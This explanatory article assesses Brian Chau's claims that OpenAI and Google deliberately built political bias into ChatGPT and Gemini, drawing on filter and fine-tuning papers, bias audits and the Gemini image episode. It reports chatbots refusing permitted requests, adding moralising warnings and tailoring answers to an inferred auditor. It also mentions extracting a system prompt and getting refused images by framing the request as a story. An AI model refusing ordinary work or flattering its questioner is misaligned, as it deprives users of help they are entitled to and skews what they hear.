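# Brian Chau's "From the New World" on political bias and content restrictions in ChatGPT and Gemini

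## Brian Chau, the newsletter, and how a chatbot's answers are shaped

Within weeks of OpenAI, an American company, releasing its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, people complained that its answers leaned to the political left. Brian Chau, a programmer and commentator who writes the newsletter From the New World, argued that OpenAI had created this lean on purpose and had described the method in its own technical papers. In early 2024 he said the same of Google's rival chatbot, Gemini. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* states that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Part of the dispute is over whether the companies deliberately gave their chatbots a political slant, meaning a consistent lean in answers or refusals towards one side. The rest is over the word "safety", which companies use both for preventing serious harm from AI and for limiting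 offensive content. Chau holds that the limits on content are largely politics presented as safety.

The debate over chatbots' answers is heated partly because so many people use them. ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, according to Brookings' *The politics of AI*.

### Chau and the texts in dispute

Chau studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, graduated and worked as a software engineer, at first writing commentary in his spare time. According to the programme notes in Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of brian chau*, he won gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, and shares the record for the youngest Canadian to do so. This background matters because his argument depends on reading machine-learning papers. It does not give him an inside view of either company,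 and his case rests on documents anyone can look up.

The newsletter's early address was cactus.substack.com, which the British opinion site UnHerd (2022) printed under an article by Chau. The companion podcast, *From the New World*, lists its author as "Cactus" and has 110 episodes. AI is one of several subjects it covers, and its guests include the organiser of a conference on birth rates and the head of an institute for charter cities.

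From October 2023 the programme notes also connect Chau with Alliance for the Future, a Washington group that opposes what it calls panic about AI, first as a research fellow and, by May 2024, as executive director. CSPI, a think tank that had him on its podcast in March 2024, described the group as recently established. Alliance for the Future is a 501(c)(4), the American tax category for nonprofits that may make lobbying their main activity, and its *About Us* page now lists Chau as a former executive director. Chau wrote about OpenAI as an independent writer, but the Gemini article ends with an appeal for donations to the Alliance. That is a reason to check its quotations against Google's paper, though not to dismiss them.

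Four texts carry the argument:

- **20 December 2022.** The UnHerd article, which points to OpenAI's content filter as a cause of ChatGPT's refusals.
- **Probably winter 2022–23.** Part one of the newsletter's OpenAI series, on content filters and on what Chau calls "values-based training".
- **Probably the same winter.** Part two, From the New World's *Why it's easy to Brainwash ChatGPT*, on why changing a model's slant takes little effort.
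- **Probably February or March 2024.** From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism*, on Google's technical paper about Gemini.

The approximate dates are based on evidence in the articles. Part two discusses ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, but never GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It also repeats a forecast of a billion dollars in revenue by 2024, which the press had reported in December 2022. In the Gemini article, Chau places the OpenAI story in the previous year. That literally means 2023, though a writer in early 2024 might loosely say "last year" about December 2022. The Gemini article cites a paper released with Gemini 1.5, which Google announced in mid-February 2024, and treats the trouble over Gemini's images as recent news.

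### Where a slant can enter

A chatbot is a language model with other software around it, and a company shapes the model in more than one step. A political slant can enter through the text the model learns from, through later training on chosen examples, through a separate filter, or through instructions the user never sees.

In a hypothetical exchange, a user asks a chatbot, "Do immigrants commit more crime than people born here?" The chatbot replies, "I'm not able to make comparisons of that kind." The user suspects political bias and wants to know where the refusal came from.

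A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns input into output. During training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, mostly from books and the web. A formula called the loss function measures the error, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Over billions of repetitions, the model comes to imitate the text it is trained on.

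In part two, Chau compares this to drawing a straight line through a scatter of points and using it to predict a new one. Chau admits the comparison is crude, but it gets the main point right, which is that different data give a different line. If most of the pages about immigration and crime come from newspapers, universities and public bodies, the model's sentences on the subject will resemble theirs. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand who tested ChatGPT soon after its release, thought this was the most likely source of its leftward lean. His explanation, published in UnHerd, is that too much of the text comes from establishment sources, whose staff mostly hold left-liberal views. If he is right, the lean could have arisen without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

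The training text produces refusals less easily than slanted answers. A model that has only been through this stage tends to continue whatever text it is given, so it might follow the question about immigrants with three similar questions, as if it were completing a survey. But the web does contain refusals, in moderators' notices, advice columns and now many pasted replies from other chatbots, and a model can learn to refuse from those.

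After the main training, companies fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of examples to change how it answers. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. If some of those answers politely refuse questions about crime and social groups, the model will probably refuse similar questions from users.

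A second method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses ratings instead of model answers. People compare two replies to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every reply a score. (The Gemini article expands RM as "Reinforcement Mechanism", but in this field it stands for reward model.) In the usual version, the predicted chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores, so a one-point lead means a chance of about 73 per cent. The company then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score well. If raters regularly prefer "I'm not able to make comparisons" to a frank answer, this training will produce a chatbot that refuses.

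Those raters may be applying their own preferences or following OpenAI's instructions. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize 'woke AI,' here are ChatGPT's rules for answering culture war queries* reported that in February 2023 OpenAI released the rules its human reviewers used on controversial topics. Some refusals may also be unintended. A model that has learned to refuse to insult immigrants may refuse a question about crime statistics because it treats the two as similar, even though no rule required this and no rater intended it.

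Chau puts most weight on this stage. He writes of OpenAI's procedure, "First it learns to read, then it learns the political dogma." He means values-targeted training, which is fine-tuning on a few examples that express chosen values. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior* explains that a language model can write in almost any tone or personality, and that the technique narrows this range to a particular set of values. In part two, Chau guesses that this should be easy because a model like GPT-3 can already write from a progressive standpoint, or from most others, so fine-tuning only has to make one of them the default. He presents this as an intuition that fits OpenAI's results and says it is not a proof.

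Rozado gave some support to the guess by building RightWingGPT, a chatbot that leaned the other way. It wrote glowingly about free-market capitalism and played down the consequences of climate change, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Researcher builds RightWingGPT to highlight potential bias in AI systems*. This shows that one researcher could deliberately give a chatbot a slant, but it isn't evidence of whether OpenAI did so.

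The third possible cause is the content filter, a program separate from the language model that scores text for categories of objectionable material. OpenAI's filter, as Chau describes it in UnHerd, had seven categories: hate, threatening hate, self-harm, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence and graphic violence. The filter gives the text a score between 0 and 1 in each category and flags it if any score passes a set threshold. Chau writes that the filter compares new text with examples that people have labelled. More exactly, it learns from those examples beforehand and doesn't look them up when it scores new text. Either way, the labels people chose determine what counts as hate.

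If the threshold for hate is 0.5 and the question about immigrants and crime scores 0.62, the system flags the question. Depending on how the company has built the product, it might then only log the flag, show a warning, or send a stock refusal. With a stock refusal, the language model may never have received the question, in which case studying the model would not explain the reply.

A chatbot's content filter can have its own bias. Rozado (2023) found in *Danger in the Machine* that OpenAI's filter flagged negative comments about some demographic groups as hateful but allowed the same comments about other groups. Rozado also reported that ChatGPT's answers to political questions were typical of the left of centre. These findings concern separate pieces of software, and a company could fix one without changing the other, though popular accounts often conflate them.

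**Hidden instructions and prompt rewriting.** Before a conversation starts, the company usually gives the model a system prompt, which is text the user does not see. It can set the tone, supply the date or rule out subjects. The programmer Simon Willison recorded an example in 2023, when ChatGPT gained a feature that lets users describe themselves. Another programmer got the chatbot to reveal the text surrounding those descriptions, which included an instruction to "quietly think about" how far each request related to them. That instruction was not political, but a line such as "decline to compare social groups on crime" would fit in the same place and would be enough to produce our refusal. An engineer could add and remove such a line on the same day without changing the model's weights.

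Prompt rewriting goes a step further and alters the request. The software silently adds words to the user's prompt before passing it on, usually to an image model. Someone who asks for "a portrait of an immigrant family" might get a portrait of "an immigrant family, smiling, in a prosperous street". The image model follows the altered prompt, and the user has no way of knowing that it was changed. Rewriting matters far more to the dispute over Gemini's images than to the one over ChatGPT's text.

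### Telling the causes apart

The user with the question about immigrants sees one sentence of refusal, and it reads the same whichever of these produced it.

Outsiders can partly narrow down what shaped a chatbot's answer. A filter depends heavily on wording, so a question rephrased in drier language may get past it, whereas a fine-tuned reluctance would persist. OpenAI also let developers use its filter separately from the chatbot, so a tester can submit the same sentence repeatedly, changing only the name of the group. People sometimes extract system prompts, as in the 2023 example, though a chatbot may garble or invent the text. The effects of training text and fine-tuning are the hardest to separate. The obvious test is to ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, but companies seldom offer the public the earlier version of their best models.

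Even a clean result would leave open the question of intent, which is what Chau's charge is about. A slant from the training text will often be an accident and one from fine-tuning a decision, but there are exceptions. A company may know that its training text leans one way and choose to leave it, and a company that fine-tunes against stereotypes may get a political lean that no one there foresaw. "Deliberate" could also mean either that OpenAI wanted a left-wing chatbot, or only that it wanted a rule against hateful generalisations and accepted whatever politics came with the rule. The second charge is much easier to prove, so it matters which one a given passage in Chau's articles supports.

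What to do about a chatbot's political lean depends on where the lean comes from. If it comes from the web, correcting it requires different data or further fine-tuning, and other companies' chatbots will probably share it, since they all draw on much the same web. If it comes from a company's rules, the company's managers can be asked to justify it and could reverse it.

Chau went to the companies' papers because asking a chatbot a thousand questions can establish that it leans, and roughly how far, but not what its makers were trying to do. In a technical paper, the makers can state their aim and describe their method in their own words. In UnHerd, Chau grants that Rozado's explanation may account for some of ChatGPT's bias, but argues that explicit company policies account for more. But a paper about a method does not establish that the company used it in the product people were complaining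 about or, if it did, how much of the lean the method caused.

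## Chau's case that OpenAI built ChatGPT's slant in

Chau rests his case on two OpenAI papers, one about the content filter and one about values-targeted training, and calls them "smoking gun" evidence.

### The content filter

Chau objects to the label "hate" in OpenAI's filter, which he thinks people have often abused to suppress opinions, and even facts, that progressives dislike. He doesn't object to most of what the filter blocks, and writes in UnHerd that almost everyone accepts limits on threats and on sexual content involving minors.

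His evidence comes from OpenAI's account of how it trained the filter. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes training examples made from templates such as "[subject] is selfish/foolish/narrow-minded". OpenAI labelled the sentence hateful if the subject was a group of people, such as Latinos, and safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. Chau objects that groups do differ in such traits. The World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, finds that Americans describe themselves as more self-interested than other nationalities do, and he expects similar gaps between the groups that discrimination law protects. He thinks a chatbot that mentioned those statistics would probably set off the filter.

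Chau's quotation from the paper starts at "We mitigate the issue" and leaves out what the issue was. Earlier versions of the filter had rated the bare phrases "black women." and "all immigrants." as hateful with high confidence, the latter probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. OpenAI's researchers used the template to pair the same insult with people and with blankets, hoping to teach the filter that neither a group's name nor an unkind adjective is hateful by itself. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the filter's score for catching hateful text without flagging harmless text from 0.417 to 0.551, out of a maximum of 1. Adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic then raised it to 0.843.

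So the passage describes an attempt to reduce wrongful flags. Chau is still right that the template makes "Latinos are selfish" hateful whatever a survey might find. But the filter's written categories allow a "neutral statement referring to group identity", though not a derogatory stereotype, so a sentence reporting survey results seems to be allowed. The paper contains no ban on group statistics. Markov and colleagues do admit that they could not fully remove the bias, and they found that the word "gay" might still raise a text's hate score. The filter could easily flag a fair question about immigrants and crime by mistake.

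Rozado measured how unevenly the filter treated different groups in January 2023. He tested 6,764 sentences for each group, made by combining 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates. The filter was much more likely to flag an insult to women than the same insult to men. It was also more likely to flag insults to liberals than to conservatives, and to Democrats than to Republicans. It gave no special protection to the old, the poor or the less educated, so the pattern was not uniformly left-wing.

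Chau blamed this on outside organisations and discrimination law rather than partisan staff. He looked up the paper's eight authors and found no overt partisans, though one was interested in effective altruism, a movement for doing good by careful calculation, and another had been a McKinsey consultant. His explanation followed the writer Richard Hanania, who argues that discrimination law makes it risky for companies to state some true findings. As support, Chau quoted another paper, with an OpenAI co-author, which recommends starting from the legal idea of "protected classes" when thinking about bias.

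Rozado's results fit that explanation badly. US federal law protects men from sex discrimination as much as women, protects older workers, and generally doesn't stop private employers from discriminating by party membership. A filter modelled on the law would treat insults to men and women alike, and nothing in the law would lead it to favour Democrats. Lopsided training examples, like those that caused the trouble with "all immigrants.", are a more likely cause of at least part of the pattern.

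The filter also explains less of ChatGPT's behaviour than Chau's argument requires. It only scores text and cannot write it, so it might explain a refusal but not an answer that argues for higher taxes.

### The PALMS paper and the reviewers' rules

Values-targeted training changes the model itself, so it could produce slanted answers. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, by OpenAI researchers Solaiman and Dennison, describes the method. The researchers first wrote down positions on eight sensitive subjects. They then prepared 80 questions, 70 on broad topics ("Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?") and ten on subjects where GPT-3 had done badly ("What makes a person beautiful?"). A professional writer wrote answers of 40 to 340 words, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the questions and answers.

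Few people would object to most of the positions, such as that the model should oppose violence, should not diagnose illness, and should be "Nonpartisan unless undermining human rights or law" on politics. Chau has a better case with the position on injustice, which is that the model should oppose "human injustices and inequalities, or work that exacerbates either". Left and right disagree about which inequalities are unjust, so a general instruction to oppose them is not neutral. The researchers seem to have known this, since they add that "lack of a position is still a position". OpenAI's public summary of the work traces the values to human rights law and to Western movements for equality, such as the American civil rights movement.

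Solaiman and Dennison compared the retrained model with the original GPT-3 and with a control version fine-tuned on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia. They put 40 test questions to each. Raters who did not know which version had written an answer scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the chosen position. The retrained model scored highest, and its answers were also the least toxic according to a separate program. The effect was largest in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. Its accuracy on most ordinary tasks stayed within 1 per cent of the original's. Of the 40 questions, 34 had no close match among the training examples, which suggests that the model had learned a general attitude and not just a few answers.

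The researchers concluded that "nearly any position" could in theory be trained in this way. Chau is right that the paper shows people at OpenAI choosing a set of values, writing them down and using 80 short texts to change a model to match. This supports the milder charge that OpenAI wanted rules against prejudice and accepted the politics that came with them, but it is weak evidence that anyone wanted a left-wing chatbot.

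It is even weaker as evidence about ChatGPT. The researchers ran all their experiments on GPT-3 and describe their dataset as "for research purposes", and nothing in the paper connects it with ChatGPT, which came out the following year. They also didn't give GPT-3 a political questionnaire, so nobody knows how far left, if at all, the 80 texts moved it.

*How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, which OpenAI posted on 16 February 2023 after two months of complaints, describes how the company trained ChatGPT. Human reviewers rated sample answers under written guidelines. This method differs from PALMS but leaves just as much room for politics, because the guidelines serve the same purpose as the position statements in PALMS. OpenAI published the part of the guidelines on controversial topics, which told reviewers not to favour any political group. It called any biases that emerged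 anyway "bugs, not features".

According to Fortune (2023), the rules listed abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights as "culture war" topics. They allowed ChatGPT to give an argument for using more fossil fuels. On genocide or terrorist attacks, ChatGPT was to describe the arguments of historical people and movements but make none in its own voice. The document dates from July 2022, before the public row, although OpenAI revised it that December. It is more direct evidence about ChatGPT than the PALMS paper, and it doesn't support the idea that OpenAI gave a partisan instruction. However, it is a selection made by OpenAI, the company accused of bias.

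The blogger Tim Boucher tried the fossil-fuel example. Under the rule, ChatGPT should have complied "without qualifiers", but it began by saying that taking a position was not within its programming. This was a single attempt, but it shows a weakness in arguing from documents, as both Chau and OpenAI do. Training can fail to produce the behavior that the written rules require, and here it made ChatGPT more cautious than they required.

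### How far ChatGPT leans

Rozado gave 15 political questionnaires to the version of ChatGPT dated 9 January 2023. Fourteen classified it as left-leaning and one as moderate. Its answers supported abortion rights, more immigration and higher taxes on the wealthy, and opposed the death penalty. When he asked directly about its political views, it mostly claimed to have none.

Fabio Motoki, an economist at the University of East Anglia, and two colleagues reported a similar lean in 2023. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a quiz that places people on an economic axis and a social one, and found that the model's answers nearly always matched its own idea of an average Democrat's. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticized the study in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, published in AI Snake Oil, because it tested an older model that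 ChatGPT did not use and worded the request so that the model always chose an answer. Another critic, Colin Fraser, found that the result depended on which party the request mentioned first, and that the model's answers mostly matched Republicans' when Republicans came first.

Narayanan and Kapoor then put the 62 statements to ChatGPT itself without forcing a choice. GPT-3.5, the free version, declined to give an opinion on 53 per cent and answered 39 per cent directly. GPT-4 declined on 84 per cent and answered 8 per cent directly. When they required a multiple-choice answer, both versions gave one about 80 per cent of the time.

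Chau later claimed that GPT-4 became more moderate. These figures show that it gave its opinions less often, which is an improvement for most users but doesn't establish that the opinions had changed. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, still found a leftward lean in GPT-4. They had it answer a Pew Research Center questionnaire 200 times as an "average American" and compared the results with a real national survey. They used a slope across 19 questions to measure how closely each set of answers followed those of left-wing Americans. The slope was 0.752 for GPT-4's imagined average American and 0.447 for the real one, so GPT-4 placed the average American too far left. The size of that gap is rather uncertain because there were so few questions and the first figure has a standard error of 0.164.

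Motoki and colleagues also had GPT-4 write freely, to answer the objection that nobody uses a chatbot to fill in questionnaires. On most themes, its "average" text was closer to its left-wing text than to its right-wing text, but the reverse was true for American military supremacy. The most awkward result for OpenAI was that ChatGPT refused to produce images of some themes from a right-wing point of view but refused none from the left. The researchers got the refused images by putting the request inside a story, and found nothing apparently offensive in them. This study supports Chau's complaint about unequal refusals better than the filter paper does.

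OpenAI's own test, from October 2025, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five framings from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of the earlier GPT-4o and o3, and that strongly charged liberal questions pulled the answers furthest from neutrality. It estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses had any political bias. That estimate makes bias on political questions look rarer than it is, because it counts all responses, including recipes and computer code, and OpenAI acknowledges that politically slanted questions are rare.

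An education blogger argued in NEPC's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?* that adding a slant to a question makes it a different question, so there is no reason to expect the same answer. This is a fair point, since a reply to "Why don't we use the military to make our borders safer?" has to discuss the military, while a reply about the border's role in the economy does not. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, said that neutral questions also drew biased answers. One example asked for a single word on which party was more to blame for that year's government shutdown. The wording is neutral, but it forces a choice, which Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to. It is more troubling that OpenAI wrote the questions, marking scheme and model answers and also supplied the grader.

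Independent tests in 2026 still found a lean, but the results depended heavily on how the questions were asked. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), the most relevant of these tests for OpenAI, found that all six models it tested were left of centre. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored between −1.10 and −1.18 on the Political Compass, on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), so the improvement that OpenAI measured between them hardly appears. When the question seemed to come from a conservative Republican, the answers moved to the right, and rightward shifts outweighed leftward ones eight to one. The paper proposes that chatbots respond to a political quiz as if the examiner leaned left, and adjust their answers to please. If so, the usual tests overstate the lean that a conservative user would see.

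*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight freely downloadable models on the Political Compass in 300 set-ups and 14 languages. Most leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the result substantially. A single run of a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how far a model leans, and many early claims about ChatGPT relied on one.

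The newest comparison of leading models, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), covers issues in Sweden's 2026 election. It found that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had closely related profiles, while GPT gave more neutral or hedged answers. On a scale from −2 to +2, the models other than Grok averaged 0.827 in favour of a third legal gender and 0.789 in favour of repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act. The first proposal is progressive and the second conservative, so mild support for both looks more like a tendency to agree than an ideology.

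### Training text, raters or company policy

Rozado first attributed the lean to an excess of establishment sources in the training text. By March 2023 he had added two more possible causes, the people who rated ChatGPT's answers (or the instructions they received) and OpenAI's design decisions, intentional or not. His later work turned to fine-tuning. According to *How Chatbots became Political*, he found that models' political preferences differed more after fine-tuning, and that the distribution was centred on the left, with no model at an extreme. Motoki and colleagues, citing Rozado and another study, also think fine-tuning probably introduced many of the biases.

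That would support Chau's newsletter series, which blamed fine-tuning as well as the filter he had blamed in UnHerd. But models answer questionnaires poorly before fine-tuning, and near-random answers average out near the centre. Debevc and colleagues warn against mistaking this for moderation in the smallest models they tested, and the same may apply to larger models before fine-tuning. The lean could already be in the training text, and fine-tuning might only make the model's answers coherent enough for it to show.

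According to Debevc and colleagues, the third explanation, raters' preferences, is the dominant one among researchers. If the raters mostly hold Western liberal views, ChatGPT can acquire the slant without anyone at OpenAI asking for it. In February 2023, OpenAI said its reviewers were another potential source of bias and that it was therefore working to publish demographic information about them.

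Chau's case has to account for the similar lean in other companies' models. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises several such findings. Rozado gave 11 tests to 24 models in 2024, and most answers came out left of centre. In 2025 the software firm Promptfoo put 2,500 political statements to leading models and found that all of them leaned left. In the April 2026 audit, the two models furthest to the left were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, which comes from a Chinese company with little reason to fear American discrimination law. Google fine-tunes its models by similar methods to OpenAI's, and DeepSeek's may have picked up some of the lean from American chatbots' text on the web. Even so, a cause that all these companies share, such as training on text from the web, explains the pattern more simply than a policy at OpenAI does. OpenAI's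 rules could still have added to ChatGPT's lean, particularly in what it refuses.

### Whether retraining is cheap

Part two of the series is more optimistic than its title suggests. Chau thinks ChatGPT's politics are superficial. His example is a request to summarise the arguments of Caldwell, presumably Christopher Caldwell, a conservative critic of American civil rights law. He calls the result an "incoherent, self-contradictory mess" and attributes it to values-targeted training conflicting with the request. He argues that a person would feel the contradiction and try to resolve it, but a model has no urge to do so.

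Chau guesses that fine-tuning only selects a standpoint the model already has. He bases this on attention, the part of a language model that determines which pieces of the input matter to one another. He reasons that if fine-tuning uses attention to link topics such as race to a progressive way of writing, it should be just as easy to link them to a different one. Solaiman and Dennison similarly guessed that their model was extrapolating from suitable text in its original training data, but neither they nor Chau examined a model's internals to check.

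Rozado's RightWingGPT is the best test of the practical claim. He fine-tuned a close relative of ChatGPT on 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer ones, using another model to reword the questions to enlarge the set. The computing cost less than $300. The new model consistently scored right of centre on questionnaires he had kept out of the training. This supports Chau's claim about price, but Rozado relied on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and the company could have denied him access. He also replaced one slant with another, and a model that treats both sides fairly may be harder to make.

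Grok, which Elon Musk launched after complaining that ChatGPT was "woke", is a larger trial of the same idea. The evidence summarized in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) is mixed. Some evaluations put Grok with the left-leaning majority, while another found it the only right-leaning model of eight. In the Swedish comparison, it took the conservative side on both a third legal gender (−0.459) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (1.922). A company can apparently give its model a different slant on some issues, but years of effort and far more than $300 have not made Grok consistently conservative.

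Chau expected open models, which anyone may copy and retrain, to stay only six to twelve months behind the best models. He thought the hard part would come afterwards, in deciding which AI tax offices, schools, doctors and police departments use, and that his own side was bad at such fights. Debevc and colleagues tested open models of this kind, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, and most of them lean left as released. Anyone who wants a different default still has to retrain them and then persuade an institution to adopt the result.

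## The Gemini image episode: Chau's account and the rival ones

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of ChatGPT's slant came from the company's own choices. Google, however, has admitted that its choices produced Gemini's strange pictures, so the dispute is over what Google was trying to do.

On 1 February 2024 Google added image generation to its chatbot, which was then called Bard and became Gemini a week later. A separate model, Imagen 2, would draw the pictures, according to Google's *Bard’s latest updates*. On 21 February, people on social media began pointing out that Gemini drew the American Founding Fathers as people of colour. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that it did the same with colonial figures and the pope. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* describes images of racially diverse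 Nazis. Other users found that Gemini would hardly draw white people, even on request. Elon Musk called it "woke" and "racist".

Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that Google designed image generation "to reflect our global user base". He said Google would keep doing this for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, but would adjust the feature for historical ones. On 22 February Google paused the generation of all pictures of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

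### Chau's reading of Google's report

In his From the New World article, subtitled "How Google Intentionally Created a Vehemently Anti-White AI", Chau argues that Google's own technical report documents the method. Section 6.3 describes the fine-tuning, and sections 7.3 and 7.4 describe its goals and the data behind it. In Chau's view, "diversity" is often a euphemism for bias against white people and men, and Google's idea of hate speech includes true statements that conflict with left-wing beliefs.

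Chau calls section 7.4.1.2 "the smoking gun". It names several datasets about stereotypes. Chau says these datasets put anti-white bias ahead of facts because they oppose stereotypes whether or not the stereotypes are true. He thinks the datasets are "likely the direct cause" of Gemini's refusal to depict white people. He also quotes a passage in which Google reports accuracy scores close to 99 per cent on most of them and calls for new ones that go beyond "binary gender and common stereotypes". Chau takes this to mean that Google had achieved near-total ideological conformity and went looking for new problems.

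Finally, Chau argues that President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, probably contributed to Gemini's politics. He says the report connects the order directly with Google's work on the chatbot. To his knowledge, this was the first documented case of a government changing a model's political views. He adds that it might amount to racial discrimination by the state, which the American constitution forbids.

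The pictures are Chau's best evidence. The errors that caused the controversy went in one direction, which is hard to explain by chance.

### What the report covers

Chau describes his source as a paper published with Gemini 1.5, but his section numbers and quotation match *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, in a version updated after Google renamed Bard. This mistake matters much less than the fact that Imagen 2, which the report doesn't describe, generated the pictures. The report's safety tests cover Gemini's text responses to text, images and video, but not the generation of pictures of people. The confusion is understandable, because the report also includes pictures that Gemini itself generated of animals made of yarn and a dog on holiday in New York. But the summary sheet for Gemini Ultra, the largest model, lists only text as its output.

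The datasets in 7.4.1.2 are tests, and the report doesn't describe training Gemini on them. Two of them, Winogender and Winobias, test whether a model relies on stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The surgeon told the receptionist that she would operate at noon," "she" must be the surgeon, and a model that picks the receptionist has misread the sentence. The third, BBQ, consists of questions about people in short passages. When a passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is that it can't be determined. The 99 per cent score, which Chau takes as a sign of ideological conformity, therefore mostly measures how accurately the model reads.

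The same example answers his complaint about true stereotypes. Even if most surgeons are men, this one is a woman.

On BBQ, Google reports an average bias score close to zero, on a scale from −1 (countering stereotypes) to 1 (reinforcing them). A model that had learned to put minorities ahead of accuracy would probably score below zero. Google also says it searched its training data for test questions and removed them. Test results can still affect training indirectly, since developers use some of them to decide what to change next. This might have influenced Gemini's text a little, but it is a poor explanation for the pictures.

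Sections 6.3 and 7.3 do describe training. Section 6.3 describes the usual sequence of model answers, ratings and reinforcement learning, with no political content. Section 7.3 lists examples from about 20 types of harm, including hate speech and ungrounded medical advice. Google's staff and language models wrote requests likely to provoke harmful replies, and Google then trained Gemini on better replies. A language model revised some of these according to principles adapted from Google's content policy, including neutrality on controversial subjects such as elections. The word "diversity" in 7.3 seems to refer to the people who write and rate the examples. Google doesn't define hate speech in the report, so Chau could be right about what the term covers, but he inferred its meaning from datasets that test something else.

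Section 7.2, which Chau doesn't cite, would have supported his argument better. It mentions guidelines for reducing bias by "providing content that reflects our global user base", almost the same words Krawczyk used about the pictures. This written aim about representation also suggests why the errors ran in one direction. Most of the world's people are not white, so a system that drew the Founding Fathers to match the world's population would make most of them non-white.

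The report also contains an example of the lecturing that Gemini's critics disliked. When Google's testers asked for a web page promoting a flat Earth, an older version of Bard wrote one. The newer Gemini called the project "ethically questionable" and recommended NASA's website, a reply Google labels "safer and more helpful". A company that counts such a refusal as progress could easily end up with a chatbot that refuses harmless requests.

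Outsiders can't check how neutral Gemini was in Google's own tests because the report mentions evaluations of neutrality on sensitive topics but gives no results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found a similar gap in the outside testing, where Google named three kinds of test but published no results.

### The executive order

Google mentions Biden's order when it explains how it chose outside testers. In 2023 it began inviting independent groups to examine its models. It chose them for their expertise, including in fields listed in the order, in companies' voluntary promises to the White House, and in the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement between governments at a summit in Britain. Most of the fields, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and an AI copying itself, have little to do with politics. One heading, "societal risks", covers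 harm from the way groups are represented, but also neutrality and factual accuracy.

Chau is right that the report links the choice of testers to the order, but the rest of his claim doesn't follow. The testers examined a December 2023 version of Gemini that Google had already fine-tuned. They designed their own tests and had no access to the model's weights. Nothing in the report suggests that an official asked Google to change an answer or a picture.

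Google might also have taken up the subject of stereotypes to please the administration, which would be a less direct effect of pressure. The history of the technique makes this less likely. In October 2023, shortly before Biden signed the order, OpenAI released its image model DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, and Platformer noticed that it was adding racial and gender diversity to users' requests.

Chau wrote that revealing the administration's full involvement might take legal or congressional action. The Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, Jim Jordan, later asked Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 15 other companies for their communications with the administration about content moderation, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. For now, Chau's claim rests on a list of testers'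 specialisms, since the request is not evidence of what the documents contain.

### Google's explanation and prompt rewriting

Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and was treating harmless requests as sensitive. Raghavan said that a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have received that image, and that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

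The first cause would explain the images of the Founding Fathers, and the second would explain the refusals. Google's account also fits the oddest images better than Chau's does, since pictures of black Nazis serve no obvious left-wing purpose.

In a post quoted by Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter on the technology business, the statistician Nate Silver wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". Asking for Vikings or ice-hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case", so Google should have seen the problem coming. This is a strong objection to the idea that the episode was an unlucky oversight, but it doesn't establish that Google wanted the result.

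Raghavan didn't say how the tuning worked. Platformer attributed the pictures to prompt rewriting, in which the system adds words to a user's request without telling the user. It said a company might do this because a chatbot usually doesn't know who is using it, and a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one the user wants. It said a company might also do this to compensate for training images that over-represent some kinds of people.

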